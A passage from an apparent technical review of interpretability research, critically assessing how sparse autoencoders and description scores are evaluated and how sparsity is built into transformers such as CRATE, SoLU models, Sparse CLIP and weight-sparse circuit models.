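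The evidence that people can read the atoms is a set of examples that Kim and colleagues chose and labelled themselves. One atom responds to empty space, and another to "multi-line text or large font text", a label that covers two different things. Nobody else named the atoms or used them to predict anything. The experiment is decent evidence that competition makes responses more selective than this particular autoencoder's, but it doesn't show that people understand the result better.

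### Controls that would settle the question

The most important missing comparison is with an autoencoder that has its own sparsity penalty and is tuned to the same reconstruction error as the dictionary. Kim and colleagues report no reconstruction errors, so their zeros may have made the reconstructed image worse. If the penalised autoencoder were just as selective, the penalty would explain the result, and the competition between atoms would add little.

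Matching the reconstruction error would make the comparison fair, but a low error doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right components. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four designs of sparse autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent, while the fourth recovered 43%.

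A second control uses a dictionary of random atoms, with the same solver and the same number of active atoms. Any property it shares with the trained dictionary, such as low cross-correlation, is not a result of learning.

Testing readability requires people who don't know which model a component comes from. They would name randomly chosen components using one set of charts, then use those names to predict where the components are active on another set. Because the aim was to describe charts, researchers should also check whether the activations are enough to identify a chart's trend. Even if a dictionary's components for lines and letters have clear names, it could still lose the information about whether sales went up.

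### Activation counts and correlations

Most studies of dictionaries report how many atoms are active on an input and how often each atom is active across a dataset. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, add a measure called dominance, which is an atom's share of all the activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|a_i(x)|}{\sum_j |a_j(x)|}$$

In an evaluation of more than 600 sparse autoencoders, the ten most frequently active atoms, out of thousands, typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and over 30% in some dictionaries. Activation tended to be more concentrated in sparser dictionaries, so a low count of active atoms may mean that a few broad atoms account for more of the activation.

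Those dominant atoms were also slightly harder to describe. Zhang and Wang gave a language model a description of an atom and three pieces of text, and asked it to rank the texts by how active the atom was. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. The model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of atoms and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and two of the seven designs did not show it. Still, a plain average over atoms counts a rarely active atom as much as one that is always active, so it can make a dictionary look more readable than it is in use.

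Atoms that divide one function between them can have weakly correlated activations, even though low correlation is meant to show that atoms carry separate information. In a dictionary for the small language model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one atom active on "the" and another active on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the atoms were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Their directions still overlap by 0.74, and adding either one to the network's activations made the same next word more likely, by similar amounts. Like the near-duplicates described earlier, they would look unrelated in a usage record.

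### Agreement across training seeds

When researchers retrain a dictionary from another random start, or seed, the share of atoms that reappear varies widely between studies. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of atoms were shared between seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 atoms for Llama 3 8B. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on the older model GPT-2. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most atoms reappeared either almost always or almost never.

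The two studies differ in model, dictionary size and method of matching, so we can't say which difference matters most. The number of active atoms can affect stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active atoms per input, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activation, like the one in sparse coding, were more stable than those that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

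The threshold for a match needs checking too. Gerasimov and colleagues accept an overlap of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Chance matches are rare at this threshold in a space of hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, but they are more common in smaller spaces. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, therefore compares the agreement between seeds with the agreement between two random dictionaries of the same size.

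Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms, which fail to reappear from one training run to another, still cover much the same set of directions in each run. They are therefore not necessarily noise, and training seems to divide the same region in different ways. Unstable atoms do matter less to the network than stable ones. They are active less than half as often, and removing four times as many of them did less damage to the network's predictions.

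High agreement between runs doesn't make an atom readable. If the objective favours an atom that combines two unrelated things, that atom can reappear in every run. Agreement tests whether the atom depends on the seed, but a person still has to work out what it stands for.

### Asking people to name components

The simplest human test is to show people what activates a component and ask whether it makes sense. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no specialist knowledge answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", so that the ratings would not depend only on the researchers. This reduces one source of bias, but a rater can still answer "yes" while misunderstanding what the component represents.

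Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested participants' understanding of features on new images. The 377 participants saw nine images that strongly activate a dictionary feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active on another image or described the feature in words. Across six vision models, participants felt most confident describing DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. But those features were also the hardest to locate, with a score of 71, compared with 86 for the best model and 50 for chance, so people's confidence is a poor substitute for a test of their understanding.

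Even a test with right answers needs a control. In an older design, people see some images that activate a component strongly and some that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the component. People should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. They could apparently rule out the wrong image without knowing what the component stood for. The ranking of the two networks reversed when their scores were measured relative to these baselines.

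The choice of examples causes another problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that most studies test only whether a description fits the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. If a neuron responds only to dogs but someone describes it as responding to animals, all of its top images fit the description, and nobody notices that cats and horses don't activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues instead measure the correlation between the description and the neuron's activations over all inputs.

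This is expensive because most concepts are rare and raters make mistakes. Online raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate correctly marks about 9 of them and wrongly marks about 129 others. Oikarinen and colleagues combine several ratings of each image, taking the error rate into account, and concentrate on the most informative images. They estimate that this cut the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

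In the user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took 25 minutes on average to work through two components. Testing a dictionary of 100,000 atoms this way would take too long, so researchers have mostly used language models instead of people.

### Description scores

A description score measures how well a short description of a component predicts its activations on new text. In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) use an automated method for this scoring to evaluate a language model with sparse coding built in. They say OpenAI introduced the method and Anthropic adapted it to sparse activations.

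Korznikov and colleagues use a typical procedure. They show a language model up to 15 passages that strongly activate an atom and ask it for a short description. A second language model is given the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the atom, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of passages it classifies correctly.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four versions of the score:

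- **Detection** asks whether a passage activates the component, as in the procedure above.
- **Simulation** asks for the activation on every token and correlates the predictions with the real values.
- **Fuzzing** marks some tokens and asks whether they fit the description.
- **Purity** asks whether the strongest activations are all examples of the described concept.

An atom can be extremely sparse and do well on several measures while its description is wrong half the time. Zhang and Wang imagine an atom that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. Suppose it is active on 100 of a million tokens: 50 about Socrates, at strength 10, and 50 about Los Angeles, at strength 4. The strongest examples are all about Socrates, so the description is "mentions of Socrates". Even if the scorer applies this description perfectly, the results depend on the measure:

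| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which the atom is active | 0.01% |
| Share of the 15 strongest examples that fit the description | 100% |
| Accuracy on 100 random tokens | 100% in more than 99 samples out of 100 |
| Correlation with the activations over all tokens | 0.93 |
| Accuracy on 50 active and 50 inactive tokens | 75% on average |
| Share of activations that the description gets right | 50% |

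A random sample almost never includes Los Angeles, so readers don't notice that the description fails. The correlation stays high because strong activations count for more than weak ones. If five such atoms are active on an input, and each is equally likely to have either meaning, all five descriptions are right only one time in 32. Five active atoms out of 128 would look as sparse as in the 2020 experiment, but the descriptions would nearly always mislead a reader about at least one of them.

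A high description score can mean little, because atoms kept close to random directions can also get one. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 and kept every atom within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction. The average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training. These atoms were not completely random, since they could still move somewhat during training, and the encoder, which decides when each atom is active, could train freely. But when the researchers instead froze the encoder's directions at random values, about 30% of atoms still scored above 0.7.

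A score of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that training found the components the network uses. The descriptions can still be correct, since even a nearly random direction may be active mostly on text about deadlines.

The scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the text collection, the sample of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the dictionary's design did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring atoms on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another barely more than expected by chance.

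Averages over many atoms were steadier. The mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, one of them computer code. An average may therefore support a rough statement about a dictionary, but a single atom's score is a poor reason to trust that atom. Small differences between dictionaries scored in different papers probably mean very little.

In some tests, a simple rule can score highly without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for such components. Because of how the software chose which tokens to mark, examples that did not activate the atom had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and those that did had 1.9. A rule that was given the number of marked tokens in the inactive examples, and only counted marked tokens, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared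 with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions.

The language models may not have used this shortcut. When Chen removed the difference in marks, the accuracy of the one original scorer that was still available hardly changed. Chen doesn't find that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when counting marks gives 0.97, so Chen recommends reporting the best rule that ignores the description alongside every score.

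Another control is to give the scorer a description that belongs to a different atom. Chen did this with new passages, cut at random points so that the scorer couldn't use position to identify the strongest token. One scorer's predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 when it used the right descriptions and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones, so the descriptions did carry information about the atoms. But a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in an atom's activations, and the test doesn't separate how much of the rest is missing from the description from how much the scorer failed to infer from it.

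## Building sparse activations into transformers

Kim and colleagues trained a single-layer dictionary that only rebuilds charts. Most large models today are transformers, which stack dozens of layers and predict text or recognise images. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. Builders can make the activations sparse by deriving both blocks from an objective that rewards sparsity, or by changing a single function in an otherwise ordinary transformer.

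### From an objective to a layer

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, took the first route. In their design, CRATE, each layer takes one step towards maximising an objective that they call sparse rate reduction:

$$R(Z)-R^c(Z;U)-\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0$$

Here $Z$ holds the token representations, with one column per token. The coding rate $R(Z)$ estimates how many bits it takes to store the tokens to a fixed precision $\epsilon$, and it is large when they point in many different directions. The second term adds up the same estimate after projecting the tokens onto each of $K$ small subspaces $U_1,\dots,U_K$, which the network learns. It is small when the projected tokens are short or lie along a few shared directions. The last term counts the non-zero numbers in $Z$. A good representation is therefore varied overall, compact within each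 subspace, and sparse. For $N$ tokens of $d$ numbers each, the coding rate is

$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log\det\Bigl(I+\tfrac{d}{N\epsilon^2}Z^{T}Z\Bigr)$$

Each layer first reduces $R^c$ by a gradient step of size $\alpha$:

$$Z-\alpha\gamma\sum_k U_kU_k^{T}Z\,(I+\gamma M_k)^{-1},\qquad M_k=(U_k^{T}Z)^{T}(U_k^{T}Z)$$

The matrix $M_k$ contains the similarity of every pair of tokens within subspace $k$, and $\gamma$ is a constant. Computing the inverse is expensive, so Yu and colleagues approximate it by $I-\gamma M_k$. They then drop the part that comes from $I$ and replace $M_k$ with its softmax, which turns each column of similarities into positive weights that add up to one:

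$$Y=Z+\alpha\gamma^2\sum_k U_kU_k^{T}Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(M_k)$$

This is an attention block. Each of its $K$ heads projects the tokens onto a subspace, averages them with weights based on their similarity, and adds the result to $Z$. An ordinary attention head projects the tokens with three different learned matrices, whereas a CRATE head uses $U_k$ in place of all three.

The second step has to make $Y$ sparser without lowering $R$. Rotating all the tokens together does not change their coding rate. Yu and colleagues therefore look for sparse activations that rebuild $Y$ when multiplied by a dictionary $D$ that is close to a rotation. They take one step of ISTA, the solver described earlier:

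$$Z_{\text{next}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(Y+\eta D^{T}(Y-DY)-\eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\bigr)$$

This replaces the feedforward block. Its activations start at $Y$ instead of zero, and the ReLU keeps them from becoming negative. If $D$ is a rotation and the step size $\eta$ is 1, the formula reduces to $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^{T}Y-\lambda\mathbf{1})$, which solves the sparse coding problem in a single step. But in that case the atoms don't overlap, so each activation can be computed independently of the others.

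Yu and colleagues call CRATE a white box and describe even its learned representation as "fully mathematically interpretable". This is the mathematical transparency discussed earlier. People can use the derivation to explain why a layer compares tokens within a subspace and why it subtracts $\lambda$, but not what any direction in $U_k$ or any atom in $D$ stands for, because training sets both to whatever helps with the task.

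### Testing the derivation

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that the attention step does the opposite of what it was designed to do. The dropped term causes this, as a case with one token and a one-dimensional subspace shows. If the token's coordinate is $s$, then $R^c=\tfrac12\log(1+\gamma s^2)$, which falls as $s$ approaches zero. With $\gamma=1$, $s=0.5$ and a step size of 0.1, the exact gradient step moves $s$ to 0.46, while the CRATE step moves it to 0.55. Bai and Ma describe a weighted form that shrinks $Z$ before adding the attention output, but it still leaves $s$ at 0.5.

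Hu and colleagues checked this by passing random tokens through 12 attention layers with random subspaces. $R^c$ was higher after every layer than before it.

Hu and colleagues then measured the whole objective in complete networks, using small photographs from the CIFAR datasets. In untrained networks, it improved over almost all of the first nine layers and worsened over the last three. Training then made it worse at nearly every layer. They suggest that the untrained layers compress too much, and that training restores information needed to classify the images. This does not directly contradict Yu and colleagues, who report that their trained networks compress and sparsify, because the objective can still improve from one layer to the next even if training makes its values worse. But it does show that training for accuracy does not also optimize sparse rate reduction.

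The early improvement is also weak evidence for the derivation, because Hu and colleagues saw it in all four versions they tested, including two whose attention steps move in opposite directions. They suspect the ReLU is partly responsible.

The accuracies of the four versions support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the literal version classified 76.9% of images correctly. Reversing the sign of the attention step, so that it does reduce $R^c$, raised this to 81.5%. Transposing the matrix that combines the heads, which the derivation doesn't justify, gave 85.5%. The version that Yu and colleagues actually use replaces this matrix with a freely learned one and reached 86.7%. Bai and Ma's published code for their language model also has a separately learned output matrix.

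The objective seems to capture something useful. Hu and colleagues trained 64 models of two widths. Among the narrower ones, the objective correlated more strongly with the gap between training and validation loss than any other measure they tried. Adding it to the training loss raised accuracy by 0.03 to 1.13 percentage points. The models and images were small, so larger models may behave differently.

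Attempts to scale the design have moved it further from the derivation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* that a base-size CRATE reached 70.8% on the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 84.0% for a standard vision transformer. They attributed the gap to the sparse coding block, which has an eighth as many parameters as the feedforward block it replaces. Using more atoms than dimensions, with two ISTA steps, added 5.3 points. Rebuilding the output with a separate dictionary, rather than the one that computes the activations, added another 2.0. They also added a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output. With these changes, a large model that cuts images into smaller patches reached 85.1%.

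Yang and colleagues maintain that the new design is still mathematically interpretable. They also report that its features outline objects in images, although the models weren't trained to do this. But two of the changes make the activations harder to interpret. With two dictionaries, the atom that detects a pattern is no longer the one the network adds to its output, so a reader has to understand both. The residual connection also lets information reach the next layer without passing through the sparse activations.

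### A language model with sparse coding built in

Bai and Ma's 2025 language model avoids this second problem. Its sparse coding block has four times as many atoms as dimensions and takes two ISTA steps. The next layer receives only the sum of the active atoms, so everything it gets has passed through the activations.

Bai and Ma trained five model sizes, from one layer and 6.5 million parameters to 12 layers and 81 million, on 100 to 160 billion tokens of text. They compared each with a version of GPT-2 with the same number of layers and the same width. Their neuron scores are simulation scores (correlations between predicted and real activations) multiplied by 100. They tested the neuron descriptions on a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts, on random excerpts only, and on eight-token excerpts covering the whole range of activation.

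| Layers | Top and random (CRATE / GPT-2) | Random only (CRATE / GPT-2) | Short excerpts (CRATE / GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 / 4.2 | 6.95 / 1.95 | 11.35 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.57 | 8.43 / 1.37 | 11.23 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 / 5.4 | 6.36 / 3.14 | 10.4 / 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.34 | 5.12 / 2.67 | 8.88 / 8.65 |

Bai and Ma report a gain of "up to 103%", from 3.14 to 6.36 in the six-layer models. Some ratios in the table are even larger, such as CRATE's random-only score with three layers, which is six times GPT-2's. These ratios are large because GPT-2's scores are close to zero. A score of 6.36 is a correlation of 0.064, which corresponds to about 0.4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Two of the three scores barely differ in the largest models, and GPT-2 scores higher on all three in the smallest.

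The averages also hide differences between layers. These are the top-and-random scores for each layer of the six-layer models:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | 10.5 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-2 | 13.7 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.9 |

GPT-2's first layer scores higher than any layer of CRATE, and most of CRATE's advantage comes from layers 3 and 4. Bai and Ma leave the last layer out of their averages because they consider it biased towards the prediction task. Including it would narrow CRATE's average lead from 2.6 points to 1.9. When they used a larger scoring model, CRATE's last layer scored 0.7, compared with 4.1 for GPT-2.

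CRATE is also worse at predicting text. Its loss was 4.06 with one layer, 3.55 with two and 3.46 with three, compared with 3.83, 3.23 and 3.11 for GPT-2. Even with three layers, it predicts text less well than a two-layer GPT-2. The larger CRATE models have about two thirds as many parameters as GPT-2, but in these small ones the difference is under 5%. Bai and Ma checked whether weaker models have more readable neurons and found that CRATE's scores rose as training continued. This is reassuring, but comparing CRATE with a GPT-2 that has the same loss would be a more direct control.

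Surprisingly, the activations that Bai and Ma scored in CRATE are denser than GPT-2's. They explain that GPT-2's feedforward activations only have to encode an addition to the representation, while CRATE's encode all of it. This makes sense, but because CRATE's activations are denser, greater sparsity cannot explain its higher scores.

Bai and Ma also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both models. If CRATE's neurons already separated its features well, an autoencoder should have little left to separate. But on short excerpts, the autoencoders raised CRATE's score by 34.8 points, almost as much as GPT-2's 38.1. On the top-and-random test, they lowered CRATE's score by 10.2 points and raised GPT-2's by 6.5. Bai and Ma take the smaller improvements for CRATE as a sign that its representations were already better. The short-excerpt result supports this only slightly, and the two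 tests disagree too much to settle the question.

### Softmax linear units and displaced superposition

An earlier design changed only the activation function of the feedforward block. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(u)=u\odot\mathrm{softmax}(u)$$

where $u$ lists the inputs to all the neurons in the block and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The softmax gives most of the weight to the largest inputs, so strongly activated neurons suppress the others. An input of $(4,0,0,0)$ becomes about $(3.8,0,0,0)$, while $(1,1,1,1)$ becomes $(0.25,0.25,0.25,0.25)$. A feature that activates one neuron keeps nearly all of its strength, and a feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it. This should encourage training to give each feature a neuron of its own.

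The new activation function made neurons easier to read, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation after the function. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their spread. With this addition, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

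To measure readability, some of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single idea explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, sparse activations raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain was smaller, but neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas that take longer to recognise.

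They later became more pessimistic about this test because it covers only strong activations, and a design like SoLU may make those clearer without making the weak ones clearer.

Layer normalisation scales weak activations back up. It divides the activations by their standard deviation, so multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change its output. For example, SoLU turns the input $(4,0,0,0)$ into a vector of length 3.8 and the input $(1,1,0,0)$ into one of length 0.5, but after normalisation both have length 2. A feature spread over two neurons therefore looks weak to someone inspecting the SoLU activations, but the next layer receives it at full strength.

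Elhage and colleagues found signs that tangled features return after normalisation. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After normalisation, far more of the weak activations had nothing to do with either word. This check was informal, and the person sorting the examples knew which were which. The recovery in performance is also consistent with tangled features returning, but normalisation can help training in other ways too. In a 16-layer model without SoLU, the extra normalisation alone raised neuron readability to about halfway between that of the ordinary and SoLU models.

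The likely explanation is that SoLU gave some features their own neurons and moved the rest into weak activations, where they were harder to find than before. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that a constraint at one point in a network may not remove the incentive for superposition. Training will tend to mix features wherever the constraint doesn't apply if that lowers the loss. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making most of its weights zero.

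Another option is to make each component either fully on or fully off. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned language models of up to 410 million parameters so that chosen activations became sums of a few fixed vectors. This reduced accuracy modestly.

### Sparse CLIP

Bai and Ma's model and the first SoLU models were easier to read but made worse predictions. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, show that this trade-off can be avoided. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. In the final layer, Qin and colleagues widened the vectors from 768 numbers to 55,296 and added a ReLU, so that no number could be negative.

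Training produced sparse activations without a sparsity penalty. Two vectors with no negative entries are completely dissimilar only if no feature is active in both, so the network has to use different features for different subjects to separate a picture from the wrong captions. In the main model, about 365 features (0.66%) are active on average. A sparser version uses 0.47%.

| | Ordinary CLIP | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
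|---|---|---|---|
| Average over six general image tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Average over six fine-grained tests | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Finding the right picture for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the right caption for a picture | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Image classification accuracy hardly changed, but the sparse models were worse at matching pictures with captions, and the sparser one was worse still. Qin and colleagues suggest that sparse features concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while the captions in this test usually mention several things.

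The extra width adds 14% to the image network's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether this accounts for some of the performance. In smaller experiments, widening the layer helped only when they also used the ReLU. The added parameters could still account for some of the performance, because a wider layer without a ReLU is linear and can make little use of them. Memory also limits the width, and a 72-fold expansion was the most they could fit on processors with 80 gigabytes.

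The evidence that people can understand the features is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Qin and colleagues used Clarity, a score for how similar the images that activate the same feature are to one another. The score was 0.559 for the sparser model on ImageNet, about 0.52 for two published sparse autoencoders, and 0.485 for the dataset baseline. But they calculated similarity with the original CLIP rather than asking people to rate it, and one of the autoencoders was trained on a smaller CLIP model.

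Most features respond to both pictures and words, so Qin and colleagues could label a feature with whichever of 98,619 words activated it most. One feature responds to both pictures of David Beckham and his name. Earlier in training, the same feature represented "goatee" and then Ryan Gosling, so builders should label features only after training ends. Another feature still combines dog roses with rose hips.

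Sparse CLIP constrains only the last layer. Everything between the pixels and the 55,296 features is an ordinary transformer, with as much room for superposition as before. People can see which features are active for a picture, but not how the network computed them. Leaving the earlier layers unconstrained may also explain why sparsity reduced performance so little.

### Where to apply sparsity and how much

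Where to apply sparsity depends on what people need to inspect. A sparse output is enough for someone who wants to search images by feature or see what a classifier has detected. Following the computation requires readable activations inside the network, preferably with no path that bypasses them. Bai and Ma's block comes closest to this, although its output is still a dense vector. In their largest model, each layer sums atoms from a dictionary of 3,072 into a vector of 768 numbers, so the atoms must overlap, and the next attention block operates on their sum.

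Both the strength and the timing of the sparsity constraint affect accuracy. In small runs, Qin and colleagues compared the ReLU with a penalty on total activation and with a rule that keeps only the 512 largest activations. The penalty and the rule made the features sparse from the start of training and gave clearly lower accuracy. With the ReLU, sparsity developed gradually, and they could adjust it by limiting how sharply CLIP's training loss separates matching from non-matching pairs. The two models in the table used limits of 50 and 40. In the small runs, a limit of 20 reduced accuracy substantially.

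Sparsity also tends to reduce performance less when the network has more components. Yang and colleagues got their largest gain from widening the dictionary, and the ReLU without extra width lowered accuracy in Qin and colleagues' small runs. However, a wider network gives people many more components to inspect.

The simplest way to check for displaced information is to read components where the next layer receives them, after any normalisation, and to include weak activations. Builders can also set every activation below some threshold to zero and measure the loss again. If the loss rises sharply, the weak activations were carrying information that the descriptions of the strong ones leave out.

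Barez and colleagues define a measure, loss recovery, that puts a number on how much is missing:

$$\frac{L_{\text{kept}}-L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}}-L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Loss recovery can be measured for a chosen set of components as well as for reconstructed activations. Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 5.0 when every activation in a layer is fixed at its average, and to 3.4 when only the components with good descriptions keep their real values. Those components recover 1.6 of the 2.0 increase, or 80%, but the remaining 0.4 is still larger than the difference in loss between the three-layer CRATE and GPT-2. Builders should also compare the result with a random set of components of the same size, because a large enough random set may recover much of the loss too.

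The most informative check is to remove the suspected route for hidden features and train the model again, though this also takes the most compute. Elhage and colleagues in effect did this when they trained SoLU models without the extra normalisation. Those models performed as well as a model 30 to 50% smaller, which gives a rough upper limit on how much the hidden features were contributing.

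## Removing connections so that computation can be traced

Readable activations, such as those in Sparse CLIP, show which components a network used on an input, but not how one component led to the next. That information is in the weights, each of which gives the direct effect of one component on another and stays the same for every input. Someone who could read the weights would therefore know how the network computes its features in general, not just on the examples they had looked at.

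An ordinary transformer has too many weights to read, and even the large ones can be misleading. In the pentagon network described earlier, for example, suppose a neuron in the next layer needs only one of the five features. Because the features' directions overlap, the neuron also picks up the other four, so a list of its connections would have five entries, four of them side effects of the overlap. Researchers call such connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful.

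*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, examines a trained one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The model correctly completes ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, dictionary features and outputs. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01. To find the connections to remove, they had to measure effects over more than 500 million tokens, because a connection's size was a poor guide to whether it helped. The helpful connections still seemed to outnumber the model's original parameters.

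Another option is to train the network without most of its connections. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao of OpenAI (not the Gao of the survey cited earlier) distinguishes this from making activations sparse. With sparse activations, each feature is rarely active but can still connect to every other feature. When most weights are zero, most neurons have no direct connection to one another, so there are no interference weights to filter out.

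### Training and pruning

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers this way on Python code. After each ordinary update to all the weights, they kept a fixed share of the weights in each matrix, those furthest from zero, and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix had only the four weights (0.90, 0.03, −0.05, 0.01) and could keep two, it would become (0.90, 0, −0.05, 0). If the next update gave (0.90, 0.06, −0.04, 0), the matrix would keep the second weight instead of the third.

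The share of weights allowed to be non-zero starts at 100% and falls steadily to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The limit also covers the weights that turn tokens into numbers, so builders can widen the network without adding non-zero weights.

Gao and colleagues leave one part of the network dense, a table that adjusts each prediction according to the current token alone. People can interpret this table easily, and including it means the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow which. They also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in a block. Combining some activation sparsity with the sparse weights improved the results, but too much made them worse.

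Even a sparse network has too many connections to read at once, so researchers look for a circuit, the part of the network that carries out one behaviour. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. In a circuit, a node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads or writes one number of a token's representation. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

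To find a circuit, they replace the activation $x_i$ of each node with

$$m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar x_i$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text, and $m_i$ is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. Fixing a node at its average in this way is mean ablation. The node still passes on a constant, but it no longer carries information about the current input. The network's weights stay as they are. The search adjusts only the choice of nodes, to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node that stays. Since $m_i$ jumps between 0 and 1, it has no useful slope, and the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

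They then take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. Before measuring this loss, they rescale and shift the circuit's output scores, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### The string-closing circuit

In one task, a string has to close with the same kind of quote that opened it, either single or double. Gao and colleagues published the complete circuit for this task, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A channel here is one of the numbers in a token's representation.

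1. The model treats the opening bracket and quote as one token. It marks a double quote in one channel and a single quote in another.
2. Two neurons in the first feedforward block combine these marks and write to two further channels. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
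3. An attention head in layer 10 has to find the opening quote from the end of the string. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and attends most where their product is large. Here the query is a positive constant and the key comes from channel 985, so the head attends to the quote.
4. The head copies a value from the tokens it attends to. The value comes from channel 460, so the last token receives a positive number after a double quote and a negative one after a single quote. The head writes this number to channel 83, and the output weights turn it into a prediction of the matching quote.

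This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate steps 3 and 4. Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The softmax then gives the quote a weight of $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or about 0.94. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the last token receives about 0.94 when the opening quote is double and about −0.94 when it is single.

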